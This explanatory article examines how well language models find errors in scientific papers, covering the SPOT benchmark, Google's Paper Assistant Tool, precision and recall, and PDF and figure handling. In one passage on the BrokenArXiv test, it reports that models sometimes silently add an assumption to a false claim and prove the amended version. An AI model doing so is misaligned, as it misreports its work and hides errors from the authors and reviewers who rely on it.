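# Can language models detect errors in scientific papers? Equation and proof errors compared with figure problems

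## What counts as an error and how detection is measured

Error detection means finding mistakes in a manuscript or published article that affect whether its results hold. Peer reviewers have traditionally done this work, but they often lack the time for it. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking dense proofs line by line can take a reviewer days, while submissions to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026. Language models can now process a whole paper at once, and researchers have been testing whether they find the real mistakes.

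Whether language models detect an error depends heavily on what kind of error it is. They have done best on mathematics, where the Google tool caught 26 of 29 equation and proof errors (89.7%), all of which the papers' own authors had admitted. They have done worse on images. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3, the best on equations of the models compared, caught none of the duplicated figures in SPOT, the study's collection of papers with author-confirmed errors. Performance on reported numbers and experimental methods is harder to judge, because many of the tests use mistakes that experimenters inserted on purpose. A high detection rate for any of these kinds of error also doesn't show how often a model objects to something that is correct.

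### Mistakes, misconduct and corrections

According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), US rules for publicly funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error and differences of opinion. To distinguish misconduct from honest error, the office advises institutions to examine raw data and laboratory notebooks, look for a pattern across the researcher's other papers, and consider whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. A model that has only the manuscript has none of this evidence. If one photograph appears under two labels, for example, the cause may be a mixed-up file or an invented experiment, and the page looks the same in both cases. A flag, meaning a model's report that a particular place in a paper contains an error, is therefore evidence of a defect but gives little evidence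 of intent.

Journals also separate errors from disagreements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Corrections and Version Control* reserves corrections for errors of fact that people should have recognised at the time of publication, and sends matters of debate to the letters page. This distinction is hard to apply when scoring a model, because an objection such as "the sample is too small" may be fatal or a matter of taste.

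The usual remedy for a discovered error is an erratum, a published notice that corrects what the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* calls a "small, isolated portion of an otherwise reliable article". Under the ICMJE rules, even a coding error that makes numbers wrong throughout an article calls only for a correction if the direction and implications of the results still hold. Retraction is for errors serious enough to invalidate the results and conclusions. Journals can use retraction with republication when an honest mistake changes a study's conclusions but the underlying science still appears valid.

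Retracted papers would make a poor test for an error checker, because a paper can be retracted even if all its equations are correct. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the 2025 guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics recommend retraction when nobody can verify who wrote a paper, or when it came from a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts.

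Withdrawals from arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review, are more useful for this purpose. An author cannot delete a paper once arXiv has announced it. According to the site's help page *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version that displays the author's reason, and the earlier full text stays available. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers with these comments. The largest category, critical errors, held 6,018 candidates, but many comments mentioned only "some mistakes". *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) kept only 1,225 after filtering for comments that made the error clear.

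### Kinds of error, and what the manuscript can reveal

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | Can a reader see it in the manuscript alone? |
|---|---|---|
| False step in a proof | A proof divides both sides of an equation by x − y without ruling out that x equals y. | Usually, if the authors write the argument out; a step that rests on a cited theorem may need the other paper. |
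| Wrong equation | A physics paper gives kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv². | Usually; finding out whether the slip affected the results may need the code. |
| Duplicated image | The same photograph of cells stands for treated tissue in one panel of a figure and untreated tissue in another. | Yes, if both copies are in the paper; reuse from elsewhere needs the other paper. |
| Numbers that disagree | The abstract counts 48 patients and the results table 46. | The conflict, yes; the correct number may need the data. |
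| Misused statistical test | Authors measure the same 20 patients before and after treatment, then apply a test meant for two unrelated groups. | Yes, if the authors name the test and describe the measurements; recomputing the result needs the data. |
| Flawed study design | Authors give every patient a drug, with no comparison group, and credit the drug with every recovery. | Often, provided the methods section is complete. |

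These kinds of error overlap in practice, which affects what a test measures. For one of its inserted errors, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a machine-learning paper to say that a model was trained and evaluated on the same data, a classic design flaw. But the paper still has its section describing separate training and evaluation data, so a language model can catch the error by noticing the contradiction, without knowing anything about good design.

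Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. Together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting something false. Detecting an omission requires knowing what a complete methods section would contain.

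Benchmarks tend to leave out errors that can be found only with material outside the paper. Son and colleagues, for instance, excluded images duplicated across papers and mistakes visible only in data or code. A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks and still miss much of what goes wrong in research.

### How a paper reaches a model

Most papers circulate as PDF files, a format designed to make a page look right in print. Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, point out that most PDFs lack even basic information about logical structure. This affects formulas most, because the position of a symbol carries meaning. For example, if the exponent in x² is lowered to the line, it reads x2. A parser, the program that turns a PDF back into text, has to reconstruct these relations.

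PDF parsers vary widely in how accurately they recover formulas. Horn and Keuper generated 100 pages containing 2,052 formulas whose correct form they knew, ran more than 20 parsers on them, and had a language model rate each recovered formula from 0 to 10. Average scores ran from 5.70 for GROBID, an older tool for scientific documents, to 9.76 for Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text). Even parsers with high averages occasionally garbled a formula badly, and a single garbled formula can lead a model to report the parser's mistake as an error in the paper. Son and colleagues ran into this problem in pilot experiments, so they had a second model correct the text of every page against screenshots. PDF parsing was also among the most frequent complaints from authors who tried Google's tool.

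The text then becomes tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Anthropic's *PDF support* gives a range of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens for a typical page, so a 30-page paper comes to about 45,000 to 90,000, which current models can hold. Jayaram and colleagues argue that reasoning is the tighter constraint, because verifying a hard proof means generating many more tokens, which can exceed what one model call can handle.

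Models receive figures as images. Anthropic's system sends the model an image of each PDF page alongside the extracted text, and OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same process. Each system shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits, then divides every image into small square patches, which serve the same role as tokens in text. The patches measure 32 by 32 pixels in recent OpenAI models and, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, 28 by 28 in Claude.

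The shrinking can be severe. For example, a full-page figure of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels might have twelve panels, each 1,000 pixels square. Under the rule OpenAI gives for o3, which predates the patch system, the figure is first shrunk to fit a square of 2,048 pixels, then again until its shorter side is 768. Each panel ends up 256 pixels wide, with about a fifteenth of its original pixels. GPT-6 Astra, at its most detailed setting, keeps the figure at full size and covers it with 11,750 patches. Old scores on figures may therefore partly reflect image handling that has since changed. However, shrinking cannot fully explain o3's results, because GPT-4.1 uses the same rule and found 44% of the duplicated figures in SPOT when given four attempts.

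Default settings also matter. Google's *Media resolution* gives a PDF page 560 image tokens by default in Gemini 3 and 4, so a figure filling half the page gets roughly 280. Google says a higher setting rarely improves text reading in standard documents, but reading text is much easier than deciding whether two grainy photographs show the same cells. OpenAI warns that its models may misread rotated images and struggle with graphs that depend on line style or colour, and Anthropic says Claude cannot tell whether an image is AI-generated. A copied panel may well be rotated or cropped, which is one reason image forensics relies on specialised software that compares images directly.

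### Recall, precision and repeated runs

Two measures do most of the work in this field. Recall is the share of the known errors that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{known errors found}}{\text{all known errors}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}}$$

A flag on something that is not an error is a false alarm. False alarms do not lower recall, so a model that flagged every line of every paper would score 100%.

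A checker with high recall can still have low precision. Suppose an editor runs one on 1,000 papers, of which 50 contain a serious error. The checker catches 45 of the 50, a recall of 90%. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound papers, or one in ten. Of the 140 flagged papers, only 45 contain a serious error, a precision of 32%.

That 32% depends on how common errors are. If 500 of the 1,000 papers were faulty, the same checker would produce 450 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. If only 10 were faulty, it would produce 9 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 8%. A test must therefore include sound papers, not only faulty ones, for an editor to estimate how many flags to believe in an ordinary batch of submissions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran their systems on clean copies for this reason, while Litvak did not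 measure false alarms.

A third measure, pass@K, is the share of known errors that a model finds at least once in K separate runs. Models vary from run to run, so more runs find more errors. A model with a 10% chance of noticing an error in any one run has a 65% chance of noticing it at least once in ten independent runs. But pass@K counts an error as found no matter how many other reported problems a person has to check. Jayaram and colleagues point out that if each run lists ten possible problems, ten runs leave a person with about 100 to sift through to find one real, critical error.

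All three numbers depend on whether a flag is judged to match the known error, and researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, the model grader. Son and colleagues required the flag to name the right location and describe the same error. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description, had a person check every grade, and warned that their scores are not directly comparable with the original scores. A real error missing from the answer key counts as a false alarm under the SPOT rules, which can make precision look worse than it is. Recall can also understate a system's ability. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) includes systems that give only their 5 to 10 most important comments per paper, and such a system may leave out a minor planted error to make room for more serious ones.

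### Where the evidence comes from

Errors that authors have admitted are the most realistic test material, because they arose in actual research and the people best placed to dispute them did not. But they are scarce: SPOT has 91, and Google's tool scored 89.7% on a set of only 29, where each error changes the score by more than three percentage points. Admitted errors may also be easier to detect than those still in the literature, because somebody has already noticed them.

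Researchers can get around the shortage by planting errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Planting errors provides known answers and enough cases to compare models, but the errors are artificial. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the distribution of errors in real papers.

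Trials with authors and reviewers come closer to ordinary use, but the respondents are self-selected. Google's tool reviewed more than 4,700 conference submissions, and the surveys drew 857 responses, 124 from one conference and 733 from the other. Authors had more reason to reply if the tool had caught a serious error in their paper than if they found its comments useless, though annoyed authors might reply too.

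In an audit, researchers run a model over published papers and count what it flags, as *To Err Is Human* (2025) did for AI research. Audits can cover far more papers than the other designs, but they start with no list of known errors, so the count means little until people check a good sample of the flags. With the hypothetical checker above, an audit that skipped this step would report 140 faulty papers when there were only 50.

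## Errors that authors admitted: the SPOT benchmark

SPOT, which Son and colleagues released in May 2025, is a collection of 91 author-confirmed errors in 83 papers. These known errors serve as an answer key, whereas in an audit people have to work out which flags are right. SPOT includes both faulty proofs and duplicated images, and every model got the same instructions for all of them, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly. The published scores are for models from early 2025, all of which have since been replaced.

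### Building the set

The papers come from two sources. The first is WithdrarXiv, a collection of withdrawn arXiv papers that Rao and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model to sort by reason for withdrawal. Son and colleagues took the papers in the critical errors category. The second is PubPeer, a website where readers can comment anonymously on published papers, often to report suspicious images. The team collected its comments by searching the site letter by letter, then searching again with common words from the titles they found. They also tried medRxiv and bioRxiv, which host medical and biological preprints, but dropped them after finding only one paper on medRxiv and 13 on bioRxiv.

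GPT-4o then filtered the comments in two passes. The first kept only comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer. The second removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material. The team also restricted the set to papers from 2024 onwards, because a model trained on a paper's withdrawal notice could recall the error instead of finding it. After these cuts, 58 WithdrarXiv papers and 215 PubPeer papers remained.

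SPOT then kept only errors that an author had admitted. A withdrawal from arXiv counted as an admission. A PubPeer comment counted only if an author had replied and acknowledged the mistake, so even errors that looked obvious were excluded if no author replied. This probably tilts the image cases towards honest mix-ups, since someone who had fabricated a figure would have good reason to keep quiet.

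Finally, human annotators checked that each error was self-contained, identifiable and explicitly acknowledged. They confirmed that the mistake was still visible in the archived PDF, wrote a short description and copied the author's admission. A second group audited their work. Of the 273 papers that reached the admission stage, 83 remained. Most contain one listed error, six contain two, and one contains three.

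### What the 91 errors are

Son and colleagues grouped the errors after reading them, without fixing the categories in advance:

- Equation or proof (37): incorrect mathematical derivations.
- Figure duplication (27): reused or manipulated images.
- Data inconsistency (18): values that disagree between text, tables and figures.
- Statistical reporting (4): misused statistical values or unsuitable tests.
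- Reagent identity (3): mislabelled or incorrect materials.
- Experiment setup (2): missing controls or misreported protocols.

We can learn almost nothing from these counts about how common each kind of error is in the literature. Duplicated figures dominated the set at first, so the team cut some, selecting by severity and field. The filter had already removed duplications across two papers. Methods errors are scarce, apparently because a reader can rarely prove from the paper alone that a control was missing, and an author can rarely be persuaded to agree.

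The kind of error also varies by field. Papers in mathematics, computer science and physics contributed mostly equation errors, while biology papers contributed mostly duplications. According to Jayaram and colleagues, 29 of the equation errors are in mathematics and computer science papers. A low score on biology papers therefore largely reflects poor performance on images.

The authors' response is a rough measure of severity. Errors led to errata in 59 cases and retractions in 32, and most of the retractions were for errors in equations and proofs. The papers average about 12,900 tokens of text and 17.5 images, though the longest has more than 46,000 tokens and some have no images.

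### The scores of May 2025

Each model received a whole paper, with text and images in their original order, and had to list the errors, giving a location and description for each. Son and colleagues ran each of ten models eight times on every paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 10.1% and 3.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and GPT-4.1 each had a recall of 6.0%, and the four open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were all below 2%. By comparison, o3 scored above 80% on four widely used tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

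A recall of 21.1% means that o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors in a typical run. If those 19 made up 6.1% of its flags, it raised roughly 315 flags in all. About 296 of them matched nothing on the list, which comes to between three and four per paper. (The paper also gives o3 a pass@1 of 18.4%, which by definition should equal its recall, and does not explain the gap. With that figure the result is still about three per paper.)

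Running o3 four times raised the share of errors found at least once to 37.8%, or about 34 errors. But four runs also produce about 1,260 flags, or 15 per paper, including some repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised about as many flags per run as o3 but found half as many errors. Llama 4 Maverick missed nearly all the errors, partly because it seldom flagged anything. Its scores imply very roughly 40 flags across all 83 papers.

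### Equations against images

Results differ sharply by error type, which the overall scores don't show. On equations and proofs, the main text gives a pass@4 of 62.6% for o3 and 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with every other model below 5%. On figure duplication, those two models scored 0%, while GPT-4.1 scored 44.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 33.3%.

The appendix covers all six categories, and its numbers differ slightly from those in the main text, again without explanation. The largest differences are for o3 on equations (67.5%) and Gemini on duplications (5.5%). The table uses the appendix's numbers for the categories.

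| Pass@4 (%) | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof (37) | 67.5 | 38.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Figure duplication (27) | 0.0 | 5.5 | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| Data inconsistency (18) | 25.7 | 36.5 | 19.2 | 29.3 |
| Statistical reporting (4) | 88.4 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Reagent identity (3) | 62.7 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Experiment setup (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
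| All errors (91) | 37.8 | 25.9 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

The contrast in the top two rows is too large to be luck. With 27 duplications and eight runs, o3 had 216 chances to find a duplication and found none. GPT-4.1 found one in about 35 of its 216 chances, but it found almost no equation errors.

Son and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, excel at equations but struggle with figures. That fits o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested with and without thinking. Thinking raised Claude's pass@4 on figure duplications from 25.1% to 34.9%, but on equations only from 1.5% to 3.0%. The weakness with images may have more to do with how particular models process images than with reasoning itself.

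More reasoning seemed to help overall. When the team ran o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, its detection rate rose almost linearly with effort.

The bottom three categories are too small to support any ranking. If a model finds one of the three reagent errors in only one of its eight runs, its pass@4 is about 17%, because half of all possible draws of four runs include that run. GPT-4.1 and Claude both scored 17%. Claude's 12.5% on statistics likewise corresponds to one error found in one run, and even o3's 88.4% is based on only four errors. The zeros for experiment setup mean that four models missed the same two errors, which is weak evidence that models cannot judge experimental methods.

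The 18 data inconsistencies are a somewhat better sample. Each of the four models found between a fifth and just over a third of them in four runs, without the extreme split that equations and images show.

### Repeated runs and "confidence"

In a single run, o3 found 33.6% of the equation errors, and in four runs it found 67.5% at least once. If all the errors had been equally hard to find, it would have found about 81% in four independent runs. The actual figure was lower because o3 found some errors often and others rarely or never.

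Son and colleagues also report that the models' "confidence" was close to zero. The term is misleading, because the figure does not come from asking the models how sure they were. The paper calculates it from the eight runs. If $c$ of the eight runs find a given error, the estimated chance that at least one of $K$ runs finds it is

$$\hat{p} = 1 - \frac{\binom{8-c}{K}}{\binom{8}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ runs picked at random all missed the error. If two of eight runs find the error, the estimate is 25% for a single run and about 79% for four. The paper then averages these values over the errors.

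Of 498 combinations of a model and a paper, only two reached full confidence, both with o3. This suggests that the models are inconsistent, and that one that catches an error in one run may well miss it in the next. But the confidence formula counts hits on known errors, so it cannot be calculated for a new manuscript. It is also the standard way of estimating pass@K, so low confidence here largely reflects low recall. The SPOT paper does not report whether flags that recur across several runs are more often correct than flags that appear once, which an editor would want to know.

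### Removing the figures

Mathematical papers also contain figures, which could help or hinder a model. To test this, Son and colleagues selected 48 cases whose errors were detectable from the text alone, excluding all duplications and any data inconsistency that required looking at a figure. They compared each model's results on these cases with and without the images, and added three text-only models.

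| Model | Recall with figures (%) | Recall without (%) | Pass@4 with figures (%) | Pass@4 without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.6 | 25.7 | 61.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.7 | 6.9 | 34.8 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (text only) | – | 15.4 | – | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | – | 14.8 | – | 38.6 |
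| DeepSeek-V3 (text only) | – | 1.9 | – | 6.7 |

GPT-4.1 improved the most when the images were removed. Its pass@4 on equation errors rose from 1.5% to 18.1%, so its near-zero score in the main test understated what it could do with mathematics. The team attributes the improvement to figures distracting most models. The test cannot rule out another explanation, that a model that reports only two or three problems per paper fills its list with figure problems.

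The two strongest models, o3 and Gemini, did worse without images. Son and colleagues call the drop modest, which is fair for o3, but Gemini's recall halved. They infer that both models had been using the figures to understand the paper. The two text-only reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, beat every other model except o3 in the text-only condition, which again suggests that reasoning mattered most for equations.

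Tests with planted errors give some support to the idea that figures distract models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, and found that the odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times as high with text alone as with text and figures. However, Pixtral-Large caught slightly more invalid statistics when it had the figures.

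The length of the papers also made errors harder for some models to detect. For 36 cases outside mathematics, the SPOT team gave the models only the page containing the error. Gemini's recall rose by 13.5 percentage points and o3's by 8.5, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL model's barely changed. Some errors in whole papers were therefore missed because the models did not examine the right page closely. A person checking a new manuscript wouldn't know which page to give the model.

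### What experts made of the flags

Scores cannot show whether a reported error that matches nothing on the benchmark's list is a false alarm or a real error missing from the list. Son and colleagues therefore asked specialists to review the output of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a handful of papers. The specialists consulted the papers' authors when they were unsure.

One was a paper in algebraic geometry by Dan Petersen and Orsola Tommasi, who withdrew it because of a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. Both models flagged problems only in Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. o3 wrongly treated the paper's formula for the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism as a misquotation. This theorem connects certain highly symmetric functions (modular forms) with the algebraic structure of geometric spaces. Uses of it in this setting are extremely rare online, and the formula can look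 different from the usual version, so recognising that the two agree takes a real understanding of several subjects. Gemini's calculation was reasonable but relied on a false statement, a mistake that a student might make.

In a second mathematics paper, the authors had accidentally assumed something that does not always hold and should have been a condition of their main theorem. On the first attempt, both models mistook parsing errors for the authors' mistakes. After the team corrected the text, o3 reported no errors, and Gemini reported several but not the real one.

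The models also struggled with a chemistry paper on covalent organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. The paper's recipes listed an acid at 0.2 M (moles per litre), its concentration before it was added to the mixture. The paper gave the best concentration as 0.006–0.016 M, which was the concentration after mixing, but it didn't spell out the dilution, and o3 flagged a contradiction. The model also flagged comparisons as missing that were in the supplementary material, which the models had not received. A human reviewer without the supplement might have raised the same objection.

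Gemini did find a real error in that paper that the original authors had not mentioned. The paper gives a surface area of 1,606 square centimetres per gram, but the unit should be square metres, a difference of a factor of 10,000. Son and colleagues describe this as the only case they saw of a model finding a genuine error outside the answer key.

The best match came from a paper arguing that human carbon dioxide emissions have little effect on the climate. Its author had used the formula

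$$F = 5.35 \ln\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

for the extra heating caused when the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from $C_0$ to $C$, but had computed it with a base-10 logarithm. For a doubling, the correct answer is 3.7 watts per square metre, and the base-10 version gives 1.6. The slip is easy to confirm once someone has noticed it, and o3 located it exactly and gave the right correction factor. Gemini missed it.

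### Weak points in the scoring

Son and colleagues count every unlisted flag as a false alarm. They defend this by noting that the case studies turned up only one unlisted error, though they concede in their limitations section that others may exist. The case studies also give some reason to doubt that every unlisted flag is wrong. On the climate paper, o3 raised five objections besides the one about the logarithm. One was that the author had confused the few years a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air with the much longer time a raised concentration takes to fall. If o3 described the paper's argument correctly, this is a real and well-known mistake that the benchmark does not list.

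Another example is a materials paper on thin films. Both models reported that it gives two incompatible conductivities for the same untreated film. The published discussion rejects several of their other flags on the paper but does not address this one.

So the true precision of o3 was probably somewhat above 6.1%, but it is unlikely to have been high, given how many flags the specialists rejected. Precision has also stayed low on similar material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a benchmark from arXiv mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. Even after eight runs, both verification methods missed about 40% of the listed errors and produced several unmatched flags per paper.

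Location matching can also count a model's correct detections as errors. Suppose a withdrawal notice identifies Theorem 4 as wrong, but the false step is in Lemma 2, on which the theorem depends. A model that flags Lemma 2 has found the source of the error, yet the strict rule would count a miss and a false alarm. Son and colleagues acknowledge that an author's note may not name every affected result.

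The instructions may also have lowered recall. The prompt limited the task to flaws that directly undermine a paper's validity and excluded purely presentational issues. But most of the errors led to errata, and some were minor. In the chemistry paper, the listed errors were mostly mislabelled samples that left the conclusions intact. A model could detect a wrong label but leave it out as harmless. This explanation is weaker for duplicated images, because the prompt listed data integrity among the things to check.

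SPOT's precision figures may be higher than an editor would see in practice, because all 83 of its papers contain at least one error.

### Reruns on newer models

The full SPOT benchmark and its published results seem not to have changed since 2025. The version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2026 reports the same scores for the same ten models. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, an October 2026 survey of research benchmarks, still describes SPOT as 83 papers with 91 errors. In the only published rerun on a 2026 model that searches found, the Google team (Jayaram and colleagues) tested only the equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science.

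No one appears to have rerun the whole set, or its 27 duplicated figures, with current models. The zero is for o3, a model from April 2025, and current models could do much better or just as badly. The withdrawal notices and PubPeer threads have also been public for well over a year, so a rerun now may use a model that was trained on them, a problem the original team tried to avoid.

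## Equation and proof errors in withdrawn papers

An error in a withdrawn mathematics paper is usually hard to find, because the person who wrote the argument once believed it. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's tool on 29 such errors from SPOT. Their test is the main evidence that newer models can find them.

### What checking a proof involves

A checker has to keep to the paper's definitions, since a step that holds under one version of a definition can fail under another. It then has to check whether each inference follows from what the paper has established so far, and whether any cited theorem applies. If a step looks doubtful, the checker can try to build a counterexample, a specific case in which the assumptions hold but the conclusion does not.

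Here is a small invented example. A number is irrational if it is not a ratio of two whole numbers, and the decimals of an irrational number never settle into a repeating pattern. Suppose a paper contains this:

A proof can fail because of one false step. For example, a proof might claim that if x and y are irrational, then x + y is irrational, because the decimals of x and y never settle into a repeating pattern and adding two such expansions gives another one. The last step is false, since √2 and −√2 are both irrational but their sum is 0.

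The first sentence of the proof is correct. The second sounds plausible, but the proof gives no reason for it. Now take x = √2 and y = 2 − √2:

$$1.41421356\ldots + 0.58578643\ldots = 2$$

√2 and 2 − √2 are both irrational (if 2 − √2 were a ratio of whole numbers, √2 would be one too), but their sum is 2, so the lemma is false.

Finding this counterexample takes some imagination, but anyone can check it in one line. A flag that comes with a counterexample is therefore much more useful to an editor than a complaint that a step lacks justification, which the author may be able to answer by supplying the missing argument. Even a counterexample doesn't establish how serious the error is. The lemma holds if one of the two numbers is rational and the other irrational, so a small correction is enough if the paper uses it only in that case. If the main theorem needs the sum of two irrational numbers,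 the proof fails, though the theorem may still be true.

Models can go wrong here by repairing a false claim instead of rejecting it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, includes a test called BrokenArXiv that asks a model to prove a claim refuted by a new paper, such as a conjecture the paper disproves. Models should reject the claim, but they sometimes add an assumption, call it "standard", and prove the amended version. A model that did the same while reviewing a paper would repair a false lemma without telling the authors about the error.

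### How Google's tool works

Jayaram and colleagues designed the Paper Assistant Tool, which they described in June 2026, to spread a large amount of reasoning sensibly over a long paper. Simply calling a model many times doesn't do this, because several calls may all spend their effort on the same section and leave others barely checked. The tool works in four steps:

1. A segmenting agent divides the paper into sets of pages that share a theme, such as theory or experiments. The sets can overlap, and the pages need not be consecutive, so a theorem near the front can go with its proof in an appendix.
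2. The same agent gives each segment a compute budget that depends on how dense and complex it is. There are light, medium and high tracks.
3. Review agents check the segments. They run on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's system for extended reasoning, or on another in-house pipeline. Each agent concentrates on one segment but has the full paper as context.
4. A synthesis agent merges the reports and removes duplicates. It also uses Google search to catch hallucinations, such as a reference to a theorem that doesn't exist, and then assembles the final review.

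The tool does not score papers or recommend acceptance. Jayaram and colleagues do not report what a review costs or how many model calls it takes.

### The test on 29 errors

The team tested the tool on the SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that had equation or proof errors. There were 26 such papers, with 29 errors. They compared the tool with a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the tool ran on. The single call found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and the tool found 26 (89.7%).

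The set is small, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of ten errors. In the least favourable case, the single call caught all three errors that the tool missed, and the tool caught 13 that the single call missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The tool's true detection rate is less certain, since finding 26 of 29 errors is consistent with a rate from about 74% to 96%.

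It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the tool's design, because the tool uses many calls and the baseline uses one. Extra calls help by themselves, as o3 found twice as many of SPOT's equation errors in four runs as in one. Jayaram and colleagues plausibly argue that repetition alone would produce too many false alarms, but they did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro by having it review each paper repeatedly with the same total budget as the tool.

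### A false step about Banach spaces

One case from the test shows what the additional reasoning can achieve. *A missing theorem on dual spaces* (Blecher, 2024) is about Banach spaces, which are spaces of vectors with a well-behaved notion of length. Vectors in a complex Banach space can be multiplied by complex numbers such as i, while those in a real one can be multiplied only by real numbers. Every Banach space has a dual, which consists of the linear measurements of its vectors. The paper claimed that a real Banach space must have a complex structure if its dual has one.

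The argument used a short proposition about matrices whose entries are vectors. Suppose a map between two complex spaces respects addition and multiplication by real numbers, and never makes a vector longer. According to the proposition, the map also never makes a matrix of vectors larger, under a standard way of measuring matrices called the minimal structure.

The single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample. Jayaram and colleagues do not print the counterexample, but the following one is small enough to check by hand. Take pairs of complex numbers (a, b), with length |a| + |b|, and the map

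$$T(a, b) = a + \bar{b}$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. This map never makes a vector longer, because |a + b̄| is at most |a| + |b|. A matrix of such pairs is the same thing as a pair of matrices (A, B). Its size under the minimal structure is the largest norm of sA + tB, where s and t are complex numbers of absolute value at most 1. Now choose

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -i \\ i & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \bar{A} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & i \\ -i & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

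These two matrices project onto perpendicular directions, so the norm of sA + tB is never more than 1, and the pair has size 1. But T turns the pair into A + B̄, which equals 2A and has size 2, so T doubles the size of a matrix even though it lengthens no single vector.

The slip in the printed proof comes just before the words "it is clear". Blecher tests the map only against real-valued measurements, but the minimal structure on a complex space also involves complex-valued ones. Blecher warns in the introduction that the paper's short proofs mostly give only the changes needed to carry long arguments over from the complex case to the real case. A reader who trusts the original arguments could easily miss a slip in the changes.

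The counterexample disproves the proposition, so the proof of the main theorem, which relied on it, fails. This does not show that the theorem is false, although Jayaram and colleagues describe it as invalidated.

### How fair the comparison is

The results table in the Google paper also lists 21.1% as the best original SPOT score, which makes progress look faster than it was. That figure is o3's recall over all of SPOT's error types, including duplicated figures. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 scored 33.6% in a single run. Across all error types, Son and colleagues report that o3 scored 34.3% on mathematics papers and 21.0% on computer science papers. A fairer starting point for the Google subset is therefore around 30%. A single call of Gemini 3.1 Pro improves on that by about 25 percentage points, rather than the 34 implied by the table.

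Some of that gain may come from the more lenient grading. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, by Tianmai Zhang and Neil Abernethy, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. They had two models grade the same o3 reports on withdrawn papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that o3 had found the author's error in 80.4% of the papers, while o3, grading its own reports, put the figure at 50.2%. The human audit of the Google grades should catch outright mistakes by the grader, but it doesn't show how many of the 26 finds would count under SPOT's stricter rules.

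The test also didn't measure precision. The grader checked only whether a report contained the known error, so a report with thirty objections had a better chance of success than one with three. All 26 papers were faulty, so the test couldn't measure how often the tool reports errors in sound papers. In the conference pilots, authors complained that the tool had marked correct arguments as wrong.

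The team concludes that if arXiv had run a single model call on each submission, it would have caught more than half of these errors beforehand. This leaves out the burden on authors, who would have had to pick the right objection out of the model's list and believe it. Researchers whose papers were sound would have received lists too.

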